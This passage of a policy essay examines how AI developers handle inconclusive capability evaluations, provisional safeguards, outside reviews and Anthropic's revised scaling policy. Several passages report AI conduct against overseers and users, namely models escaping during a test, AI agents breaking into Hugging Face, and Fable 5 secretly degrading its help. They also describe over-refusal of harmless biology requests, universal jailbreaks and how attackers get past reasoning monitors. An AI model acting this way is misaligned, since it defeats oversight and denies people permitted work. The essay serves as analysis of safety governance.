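The safeguards stayed in place, and Anthropic released the successor, Claude Opus 4.1, under the same precaution. In September, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) still said the company could not rule out the risk. It mentioned a 2024 laboratory pilot, with only eight participants, in which access to Claude had made no visible difference. Even the participants without Claude did surprisingly well, which suggested that a lack of practical skill might be less of an obstacle than many had thought. The larger wet-lab trial did not settle the question either. A year later Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty,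 that a much more capable model had crossed the threshold.

Removing safeguards is much harder to justify than adding them. In the earlier example with three options, even a null result from a fairly good test left the chance of danger far too high for release without added safeguards. A developer that follows this reasoning will seldom find evidence strong enough to remove safeguards that work and impose little burden, so a provisional classification can easily become permanent.

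### ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT Agent, which can do multi-step research and operate websites for its user. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT Agent could do this but treated it as High anyway.

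OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of the threshold, and that several recent gains, though each looked minor, could together take a model across it. This is a good argument against comparing each model only with the one before it, since a developer could then cross a threshold without noticing.

The test results were again mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, chose ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. ChatGPT Agent answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. But ChatGPT Agent did worse than the median expert at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Seven other experts thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, although some of its mistakes could set semi-experienced users back months.

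OpenAI also tested people with scientific training in fields other than biology on two topics related to biological weapons. On one topic, those with ChatGPT Agent averaged 50.5 percent and those without it 44.7 percent. On the other, the averages were 36.9 and 37.8 percent. The study was designed to detect only a large effect, and its results are good evidence against a large effect but do not rule out a moderate one. The study also used a pre-release version of the public product, so it did not measure what the model could do without safeguards.

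Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that releasing the system without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, praised the decision in *Risky Business* as an example for other developers. *ChatGPT Agent*, a more critical post about the tests and safeguards, points out that OpenAI did not say whether it had introduced the security controls for the High level, and that outsiders could hardly check such a claim. OpenAI later classified gpt-5-thinking as High too, again without definitive evidence.

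Google DeepMind followed on 1 August 2025. Its framework sets an alert threshold below each "critical capability level" so the company has warning before a model becomes dangerous. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company needed further study to determine whether it had also reached the critical level, at which a model could significantly help someone with few resources cause mass casualties. In the meantime it released the model with added safeguards, which it justified in an internal safety case.

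Within about three months, three companies released models with safeguards they were not sure they needed. Anthropic used them because it could not show that its model was far enough below a threshold, OpenAI because it was concerned about the sum of many small gains, and Google DeepMind because its model had reached a warning level set in advance. A separate warning level is the easiest of these triggers to apply consistently, because the company can act without first arguing about the threshold itself. But Google DeepMind kept the details of its threat scenarios secret, so outsiders could not check whether it had set the warning level correctly.

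### Was the evidence too weak?

Shortly after the release of Opus 4, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, examined the biology tests of eight AI companies. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons.

One reason was that many of the tests were question-and-answer benchmarks. These made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biology tests, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Most of the public benchmarks had quickly become saturated, and a high score was ambiguous because written questions leave out much of real laboratory work.

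Companies also published too little about their other tests. Anthropic did not explain how it chose its limits of 2.8 and 5 times, or how it scored the plans. Ho and Berg noted that because the internet group scored 25 percent, the group using the model would have had to score 125 percent to reach a ratio of 5. If scores could not exceed 100 percent, no model could have reached the level Anthropic associated with significant added risk, and the trial could only have shown that the model was acceptable or left the question open.

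Sceptics about AI and biological weapons also argue that attackers need manual skills and a well-equipped laboratory, which the tests hardly measured. Ho and Berg thought this objection had some force but might overstate the importance of manual skill. They also noted that many people already have access to laboratories.

Despite these criticisms, Ho and Berg considered Anthropic "largely justified" in adding the safeguards. The tests could not show the danger was real, but they made it plausible, and nobody had good evidence against it. Whether this argument works depends on who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic had to show that its model was far enough below the threshold, so the weaknesses Ho and Berg found in the tests counted against releasing Opus 4 without the safeguards. If evaluators had been required to prove danger instead, the same weaknesses would have been a reason to release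 it without them.

But if weak evidence were always enough to require safeguards, a developer could never release anything without them, since some danger is always untested. There were also positive grounds for concern about Opus 4, including a score above 80 percent on one virology task and the specialists' report. These justified narrow filters on biology, but they would have been a much weaker reason to withhold the model from everyone.

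Ho and Berg described another problem with relying on each company's own tests. OpenAI's o4-mini was about as capable overall as Opus 4, but nobody outside the companies knew how it would have done in Anthropic's planning trial. Four of the eight companies, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had published nothing about whether they tested for biological risks. A company that doesn't test never gets an inconclusive result, so a rule based on test results will mostly restrict the companies that test most thoroughly.

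### Claude Mythos Preview

A developer can also limit who gets a model instead of filtering what it does for everyone. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave it only to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. The first participants included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this "differential access", because it gives defenders a strong model before attackers can use it.

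Filters work poorly against this danger because defenders and attackers both need to find flaws and may send the model identical requests. Knowing who sent a request can therefore be more useful than knowing what it says. But if access depends on who is asking, smaller organisations have to wait, even though they may be just as exposed to attack.

Mythos Preview was clearly good at hacking, but it was less clear how much danger it posed. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, which would be a more dangerous ability.

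In June, Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find on whether Anthropic had exaggerated. Sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks and that its release had not led to a catastrophe. The review distinguished between finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. It found that Mythos Preview was a real advance in turning flaws into attacks, about seven months ahead of the trend and well ahead of GPT-5.5.

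Organisations reported many more flaws during Project Glasswing, but they were also spending much more on looking for them, so nobody could tell how much of the increase was due to the model. The model's advance in building attacks is a good reason to keep it from the general public. But if it added little to the search for flaws, the selected organisations also gained less from having it early, which weakens the case for a limited release.

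The sceptics' comparison with GPT-5.5 is only weak evidence that Anthropic was too cautious. GPT-5.5 was behind in the skill that mattered most for attacks, and we can learn little about the risk of a rare disaster from a few months without incident after one release.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic extended access in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for general use, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Classifiers check each request first, and the system refuses some of those they flag as high-risk. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* reports that the system passes the other flagged requests to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

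Anthropic's May 2025 policy had already listed this kind of downgrade as a possible interim measure. When the developer is unsure about the danger, downgrading has an advantage over refusal because a legitimate user whose request is wrongly flagged still gets an answer, while an attacker gets only the help that a public model already offered. The method depends on the weaker model being safe enough, and it becomes less reassuring as the fallback models improve.

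### What provisional safeguards cost

The most visible drawback of stronger safeguards is that they block legitimate requests. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had recently joined Anthropic, said the safeguards on Fable 5 were "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Silicon Canals. Anthropic said it was working to wrongly block fewer biology requests, and that approved biologists could use the unrestricted version, Claude Mythos 5, through a separate access programme.

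Even a low error rate affects many people. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a version of the classifiers that raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 more refusals per million requests. Suppose ten of those million requests came from someone trying to build a weapon. Even if the classifiers caught all ten, they would block about 380 harmless requests for each dangerous one. This can still be worthwhile if the harm prevented is large enough, but biology researchers will have harmless requests refused much more often than other users will.

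OpenAI deliberately accepted that it would block some harmless requests. On a set of difficult examples, its main biology monitor caught 84 percent of the content it was supposed to block, but about 35 percent of what it flagged was harmless. A less sensitive monitor would block fewer legitimate requests but miss more dangerous ones. Google DeepMind also reported that Deep Think sometimes refused harmless requests.

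Safeguards also take computing power and staff. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the classifiers that raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points also increased computing needs by 23 percent. The paper presents a newer system that is more robust, needs much less computing power and is less likely to block harmless requests. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic expected that meeting its ASL-3 security standard would require 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or related tasks. These demands are harder for a small developer to meet than for a large one.

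Safeguards can also obstruct the testing that is supposed to settle the question. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also required users to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days, so some evaluators withheld test questions they wanted to keep private. Developers can avoid much of this problem by giving evaluators a version without safeguards, which they have to do anyway to find out what the model can do.

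A restriction may be harder for attackers to get around if they don't know about it. Silicon Canals reports that when Fable 5 detected certain kinds of work on building frontier language models, it gave worse help without notifying the user or switching to Opus 4.8. But when a restriction is hidden, honest users can't tell whether a poor answer reflects the model's ability or the restriction, and evaluators who don't know about it will underestimate the model.

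### When the middle course fails

Provisional safeguards are useful only if they withstand attack. Before the release of ChatGPT Agent, AISI found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions. OpenAI fixed all seven, but nobody can know how many others remained. The testing group FAR.AI spent 40 hours on the system and found three ways to defeat some of its layers of defence. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and use of tools, so the whole system might fail if an attacker got past the monitor.

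The monitor's average detection rate, even if good, provides little protection against a universal jailbreak. If the monitor misses 16 percent of dangerous exchanges, independently each time, an attacker who needs five answers will get all five past it only about once in 9,500 tries. With a universal jailbreak the misses are no longer independent, because the method that works for the first answer will probably work for the next four.

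Testing safeguards runs into the same statistical problem as testing capabilities. When attackers hired by the developer fail, that only puts an upper bound on how often other attackers could succeed. A developer that cannot rule out a dangerous capability and relies on barely tested safeguards has replaced one inconclusive result with another. Fixing new jailbreaks quickly helps if the developer still controls the model. Anthropic's 2025 policy acknowledged that safeguards might be unable to pass its tests once a developer had published the weights.

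Releasing with stronger safeguards also fails when the danger arises before release. Filters on customers' requests don't stop a model from escaping during a test, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, or from speeding up AI research inside the company. These risks matter most before launch, so a developer has to classify such a model provisionally while it is still in training and restrict what its own staff can do with it. OpenAI did this with Astra in August, almost four weeks before the general release.

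Finally, the developer needs a suitable safeguard to add. Anthropic had prepared ASL-3 before it released Opus 4, but its policy did not yet specify ASL-4. For AI that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, the company expected to need at least enough security to keep states from stealing the weights. If it could not meet a required standard or find an adequate interim measure, it had promised to withdraw the model from users or, if the problem was security, to delete the weights, though it thought this would rarely be necessary. When a model may have crossed a threshold and there is no workable safeguard, treating it as though it had crossed means a halt, which gives the developer a much stronger reason to decide that the model is still below the threshold.

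## What happens when the next safeguard is too costly

A company that has no workable safeguard for the next threshold still judges the evidence about its own model. If it finds that the model has reached the threshold, it could lose months of work and its lead over competitors.

Suppose that missing a danger would cost the company 200, through lawsuits, lost customers and its own share of the harm. If it finds that a model has crossed a threshold, it has to add a safeguard that costs 1 and removes the danger. The company is better off making that finding whenever the chance that the model has crossed is above 1/200, or 0.5 percent. If the finding instead leads to a halt that costs 100, the chance has to be above 50 percent. So if the chance is 10 percent, a company that follows its own interest will find that the model has crossed when it would have to add the safeguard, but not when it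 would have to halt, on the same evidence.

Accepting more risk when the alternative is more expensive can be reasonable, but it becomes a problem when the expense changes the reported finding as well as the decision. Suppose a company estimates a 10 percent chance of danger and goes ahead because a halt would cost too much. If it says so, outsiders can dispute both the estimate and the reasoning, but they learn neither if it announces only that the model has not reached the threshold.

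Assessors can lower their estimate of the danger without lying, because they choose which tests to count, what score is worrying, how to treat disputed runs, whom to consult and how to combine the answers. If five such choices each lower the estimated odds of danger by a quarter, a 10 percent chance becomes 2.6 percent, even though each choice may look defensible on its own.

The burden of proof can shift in the same way when a company judges its own case. Anyone who suspects danger then has to persuade the company, usually with less access to the evidence, much as the engineers at Morton Thiokol had to persuade managers who wanted to launch.

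### Sixteen colleagues and Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the first AI research threshold in the company's policy, which a model would reach if it could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. Most of its automated tests of this ability were saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

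The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and surrounding software. Five of the 16 participants at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

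A different finding would have required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model that pursues its own goals and explaining how it had reduced them. It would not have forced a halt. Anthropic had already promised similar reports for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February. The pressure on this judgement was therefore moderate, but it would have been much greater at the next AI research threshold, for which Anthropic expected to need security that could keep out state attackers.

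METR examined the argument after Anthropic repeated it in a wider risk report that month. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1 percent and someone who put it at 45 percent would both have ticked that box. Such an answer would not have helped the developer in the earlier example choose, because any of the three options could be the best choice when the chance of danger is below 50 percent.

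METR also thought the wording could have influenced the replies. The survey's title included ASL-4, the safety level the results might trigger, and its opening line described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The heading above the crucial question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

The follow-ups were another possible source of bias, because Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But even neutral follow-ups can bias a result if only one side receives them. Suppose eight of 16 people believe that a model has crossed the threshold and eight believe it has not, and two in each group misread the question and give the wrong answer. The survey still shows eight on each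 side. If the company then questions only those who answered "crossed", it corrects two mistakes but leaves the two in the other direction, and reports six people who believe the model has crossed the threshold instead of eight.

One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR (2026) considered it inaccurate to count this person among those who thought the model was below the threshold, and expected Anthropic to correct the report. That left 15 people who put the chance below 50 percent. If they were a random sample, as many as 18 percent of all staff could still have disagreed, by the same formula used for runs of failures.

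METR doubted that staff could judge the matter well. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced software developers thought AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, when they had actually taken 19 percent longer. This suggests that the impressions of Anthropic's staff were a poor measure, but not that the staff underrated Opus 4.6, since the developers in the trial overrated AI.

METR also objected to asking whether Opus 4.6 could completely replace a researcher, because a negative answer was not enough to show that the risk was low. A model that ran all the experiments, wrote the code and analysed the results could greatly speed up AI progress even if people still chose the direction of research.

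### A verdict after release

METR found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. On that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's claim that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. It accepted the claim because of other evidence. Its own tests suggested that the model was not capable enough, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of research.

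METR began the formal review on 6 March, finished it on 27 April and published it on 8 May, while customers were already using the model. Anthropic's written policy placed the burden of proof on the developer. An outside reviewer found that the evidence Anthropic presented did not meet that burden, but the finding did not affect the model. In practice, the default was to release, and some of the evidence later used to justify the release existed only because the model had been released.

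Relying on outside use to reveal what Opus 4.6 could do was tolerable. Many people outside the company tried to automate their work with it, so a large unexpected ability would probably have come to light, and harm from faster research would have taken time to build up. The same approach would be terrible for finding out whether a model can help someone make a pandemic virus, because the first credible evidence might be an outbreak.

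The review was also slow compared with the pace of model development. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, a month after the review began, and METR had to state that its conclusions did not apply to the new model.

### The end of the implied pause

On 24 February, two weeks after publishing its finding on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced its policy. It said three problems had together made the old one unworkable. It had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, which left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. American politics had turned against regulation. And some of the safeguards needed at higher levels were more than any single company could put in place. As an example, Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls protection against the most capable states "currently not possible".

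Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Instead, it separated the measures it would take whatever its competitors did from its recommendations for the whole industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) describes the main changes.

| | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of February 2026 |
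|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards are out of reach | Anthropic implied that it would pause | No implied pause; Anthropic publishes its reasons for going ahead |
| Effect of competitors | Anthropic started from strict safeguards and might relax them if others lacked them | Anthropic starts from its current safeguards and strengthens them if others do or if it has a clear lead |
| Protecting weights from theft by states | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the industry |
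| AI research threshold | Automating an entry-level researcher's work, with a second threshold for dramatic acceleration | Compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one |
| First duty at that threshold | Write an affirmative case that risks are acceptable | Pursue the relevant goals in a published safety roadmap |

Within weeks, the disputed question about Opus 4.6 no longer mattered under the policy, because the new threshold was roughly the same as the second of the old ones. Anthropic kept its existing biology safeguards and promised to maintain them.

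Two kinds of document now serve much of the implied pause's intended purpose. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public but non-binding goals, such as building centralised records of critical AI development and searching them for sabotage by people or AI systems. Every three to six months, a Risk Report assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including those it uses only internally if they add significant risk. Anthropic must also explain in the report why it is going ahead. If part of the reason is that competitors pose similar risks anyway, the report must be approved by Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake that helps choose the board.

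Anthropic has revised the text several times since. In April, with version 3.1, it made explicit that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, even if the policy doesn't require it. Later that month it gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. None of the announced changes restored the implied commitment to pause.

### Karnofsky's argument

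Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, led the rewrite. Speaking for himself, he said the old policy had distorted Anthropic's assessment of risk. If the company had found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down alone. Karnofsky thought this would greatly damage the company while doing little good for the public. He described enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

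This is unusually good evidence that the incentive exists, because it comes from someone who worked on these decisions and had little reason to invent it. It is much weaker evidence about how the incentive affected any particular finding, because someone inside the company would find it hard to notice a bias they share with their colleagues.

Karnofsky's other main point was that a company may be unable to show either that a risk is low or that it is high. Suppose a company may call a risk low only if it can show that the chance of danger is below 1 percent, while governments and competitors will act only once someone has shown that it is above 50 percent. A model can stay between those limits for a long time. Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the danger was real more than nine months after it added safeguards to Opus 4.

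Companies wrote the first policies hoping for a single threshold at which they would strengthen their own safeguards and have the evidence to persuade everyone else. Karnofsky came to think that no such threshold existed. A company that paused before the evidence could persuade others would look alarmist, and its competitors would see an opportunity instead of a warning. He expected this to matter soon, because Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to build security against state attackers that quickly without something close to a pause.

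He also thought that targets work best when they are difficult but achievable. The requirement to resist jailbreaks had led many departments at Anthropic to cooperate on work they might otherwise have neglected. The requirement to stop states from stealing the weights was so far out of reach that it led to either desperate gambles or ordinary improvements made in the hope that the deadline would not arrive.

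The argument describes one company's incentives well, but it changes the rule for inconclusive evidence. If the developer bears the burden of proof, failing to show that a model is safe is a reason not to proceed, whether or not anyone else is persuaded of the danger. Karnofsky replies that pausing alone adds little safety while rivals continue. That depends on how close the rivals are and what they would do, and a company that wants to proceed has an incentive to judge those questions in its own favour.

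### A mixed reception

Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, at first reacted rather negatively because they thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They thought a pause would have been a credible signal because it was costly, and they doubted that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would cause the same reaction if the company went ahead anyway. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

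Many people had understood Anthropic's old commitment as binding, despite its escape clause about competitors' safeguards. Williams and Freund thought that the company had failed to correct the misunderstanding and that some people would now trust its other promises less. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression.

Another criticism was that if one company can't solve the problem alone, as Anthropic argued, it should push harder for laws that bind everyone. Anthropic could also have made more promises that it could keep on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before releasing its most capable models.

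Williams and Freund became more positive after comparing Anthropic's options. The company could have kept its promise and paused, at the risk of falling behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the escape clause, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its model added little risk. Or it could openly drop the promise, explain why and offer something else. They preferred the third option because they thought an honest policy was better than a commitment the company would not follow.

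That comparison is persuasive only if Anthropic would not have paused. Williams and Freund already considered a pause unlikely, but even a small chance of one has some value, and so does the embarrassment of breaking a clear promise. What Anthropic offered in return also depends heavily on its own judgement, because it sets its goals, decides whether it has met them and chooses what to redact. One of its first goals was to launch ambitious research projects on security, which was easy to meet because the projects only had to be started. On 2 April, less than six weeks after publishing the goal, Anthropic announced that it had launched them, and it replaced the goal with more specific ones.

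### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic nevertheless slowed down voluntarily that autumn. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up. The break-in at Hugging Face also alarmed him. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

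*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, announced the first steps. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company had raised the safety and security standards it wanted to meet before training. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and setting up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

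Anthropic separately paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that setbacks in launching models had caused "costly delays". The pause is close to what the old policy would have required of a company with inadequate safeguards, although Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 only three weeks before the announcement.

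Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay in training. Anthropic therefore didn't have to find that a model had crossed a threshold before it acted. According to WPXI, METR had recently estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If Anthropic's policy had required a pause when the pace of progress doubled, the company would have had a strong reason to dispute that estimate. Its current policy allowed it to slow down without settling whether the pace had doubled.

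But a delay without a trigger also has no clear end. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides when its progress is satisfactory, and that no outsider saw the original starting date or will see the new one. METR's staff inside the company could perhaps confirm the dates, but they would find it harder to judge whether the progress is satisfactory.

The six-week delay will do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median estimate of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay would postpone them by only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so the company can start the later run with better methods.

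The same group expects more from Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research. It estimates that keeping to this wait throughout the period of rapid AI progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. Even the longer wait would provide much less than the year or two that Amodei wanted, because researchers can continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

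These estimates depend on an uncertain model of future progress, and they do not measure everything a delay can achieve. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. But if the delay set progress back by only a few days, as the estimates suggest, it is weak evidence about what Anthropic would do if a finding required a real halt.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the announcement came amid growing criticism from the AI safety community. The criticism may have made it easier for Anthropic to slow down, since outside pressure can offset some of the downsides of caution.

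### How OpenAI's pauses differed

OpenAI's decisions to slow down in 2026 mostly followed particular events or findings, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, the inconclusive tests of Astra, and OpenAI researchers' concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI could not easily doubt the evidence from the break-in. KTVU reports that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Managers can dismiss an ambiguous test score much more easily than damage that someone outside the company can see.

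OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the highest level in its framework only two days before it announced the model's general release, with stronger protections. By then, the finding did not require a long halt. The case shows that a company will report a crossed threshold when it has safeguards it considers adequate. It is weak evidence that a company would do the same when it lacks those safeguards and the finding would be expensive.

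According to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to slow development after September but kept releasing their most advanced models, saying they wanted to slow the work, not stop it. Outsiders know less about how much OpenAI slowed its training than about Anthropic's planned dates, and can't compare the two delays in detail. Neither company has yet faced a long halt that it could have avoided by interpreting ambiguous evidence favorably.

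### Outside judges

The most direct remedy is to let someone other than the developer judge the evidence. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should regulate itself, given that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. Even a sincere executive in that position has a large stake in how the evidence is judged.

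Outside reviewers can find flaws in a company's evidence. When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 evidence, it found a miscounted answer, a scale that could not measure low probabilities and a gap in the main argument. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It didn't, and it made no redactions, but a reviewer who needs permission to publish may hesitate to write something the company would dislike. METR wanted future agreements to let the company redact text but not veto publication.

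Finding independent reviewers is difficult even if they have no veto. Karnofsky wanted reviewers with no shares in Anthropic and no other important connections to it, and pointed out that many of its employees share social circles with the people who evaluate AI. Those employees could also become major donors to the nonprofits doing the reviews. A government agency would avoid some of these ties, but Karnofsky thought agencies were unlikely to want to comment publicly on individual companies.

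Under the February policy, Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a model is extremely capable and the company has heavily redacted the report. The Trust can ask for one at other times. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi observes that the Trust had not asked for a review of the August 2026 report, and thinks it should at least ask for one of the next report. An optional review is least likely when everyone inside the company finds the report convincing, which is also when a shared bias would be hardest to notice.

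Reviewers can also work across several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it assess the risks from AI agents they used internally. A reviewer who sees all four companies can notice when one draws a more reassuring conclusion than the others from similar evidence. But the companies took part voluntarily, so one that expected a bad result could decline next time.

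An outside judge also needs some power over what happens next. Lifland supports Amodei's proposal that the government should be able to block dangerous models, including those for internal use. He concedes that officials would have to make many disputed judgements because the science of risk assessment is immature. But he considers this better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own activities. Officials have biases too. They may get more blame for a disaster than for blocking a useful model, which would push them towards too much caution.

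### Neutral surveys

Some improvements to staff surveys take little effort. METR recommended that Anthropic survey more people and let them give any percentage, or at least add an option such as "below 1 percent". It also recommended neutral wording and a description of how long each person had used the model. If a company needs to clarify answers, it should contact a random selection of respondents, including those who saw no danger.

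A company could also check the forecasts afterwards. Anthropic asked about the following three months, so by May it could have compared the answers with what Opus 4.6 could do by then. After several models, it would know which staff tend to be right and whether the group usually underestimates the models. METR suggested tracking other signs of acceleration, such as how efficiently new algorithms use computing power and how much the company spends on research.

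Better surveys would remove avoidable errors, but the people answering would still share an interest in the result. An employee who knows that a high estimate could stop the company's next model may give a lower one without noticing. Surveys are therefore more useful as one source of evidence than as the main basis for ruling out a capability.

### Standards fixed before testing

Medical researchers often register in advance what result would count as success, so that they can't choose a more convenient measure after seeing the data. AI developers can likewise state before testing which scores would rule a capability in, which would rule it out, and how they will count disputed runs.

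Anthropic's experience shows how easily a company can change such standards. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic acknowledged that it had replaced the specified autonomy tests with others it thought were better, and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation methods. In May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4 under the stronger ASL-3 protections, it narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It had respectable reasons for this. Karnofsky thinks that protecting the weights from such employees would have been unrealistic in the time available. But a company that changes a standard just before it has to meet it can't expect outsiders to know whether it was correcting a mistake or avoiding a burden.

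Fixed standards also have a weakness, because nobody can foresee which tests will saturate or which threats will matter most. Karnofsky argues that rigid promises can force a company to spend its effort on the wrong things. A reasonable compromise would be to let developers change a standard but keep the old one for the model being tested and apply the new one only to the next model. Developers could also decide beforehand what a saturated test means. If Anthropic had been required to treat a saturated test as inconclusive, and then to act as though the model had crossed the capability threshold, it would have needed much stronger evidence to replace the tests with the survey.

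### Separating the finding from its consequences

Anthropic chose to make its obligations depend less on its findings. Karnofsky expected this to make Risk Reports more honest, because their writers could avoid a pause without arguing that a model was below a threshold.

The record since then is short and ambiguous. Anthropic has found that a model crossed its lower biology threshold, for which it already had safeguards, but not the higher one or the AI research threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought its models had reached the AI research threshold. Anthropic's findings are consistent with a company that still avoids conclusions with burdensome consequences, but also with an honest company whose models lie between the thresholds. Crossing the AI research threshold no longer implies a pause, but it could still worry investors and regulators, so Anthropic has removed only part of the pressure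 to avoid that conclusion.

Separating risk estimates from decisions can also go too far. If a finding of high risk has no consequences, the evaluators may be free to report it, but the public only learns of a danger that the company continues to create. The United States has a better arrangement for air safety. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it does not regulate airlines or have to defend the cost of its recommendations. The Department of Transportation, whose aviation agency makes the rules, must respond to the Board in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal. An AI developer could likewise have one group estimate the risk and require executives to respond publicly to that estimate before they proceed.

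Smaller steps between ordinary safeguards and a complete halt would reduce the pressure further. In the calculation at the start of this section, the company ignored a 10 percent chance of danger because the only safeguard left was a halt that cost 100. If it could remove most of the danger for 10, by keeping the model in a secure cluster or limiting it to a few vetted users, it would have much less reason to dispute the evidence. These steps need to exist before the tests begin, since a company that has to invent them afterwards must again choose between halting and finding that the evidence doesn't require a halt.

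## Where laws and bills place the burden

Anthropic could drop its implied commitment to pause because it had written the commitment itself. A developer can't rewrite a statute, so a statute's wording matters more. The legal effect of an inconclusive evaluation depends on who has to produce evidence, how strong the evidence must be, who judges it, and what happens to the model if the evidence doesn't settle the question or the authority runs out of time. Legislators have mostly been clear about who has to write the documents, but much vaguer about what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

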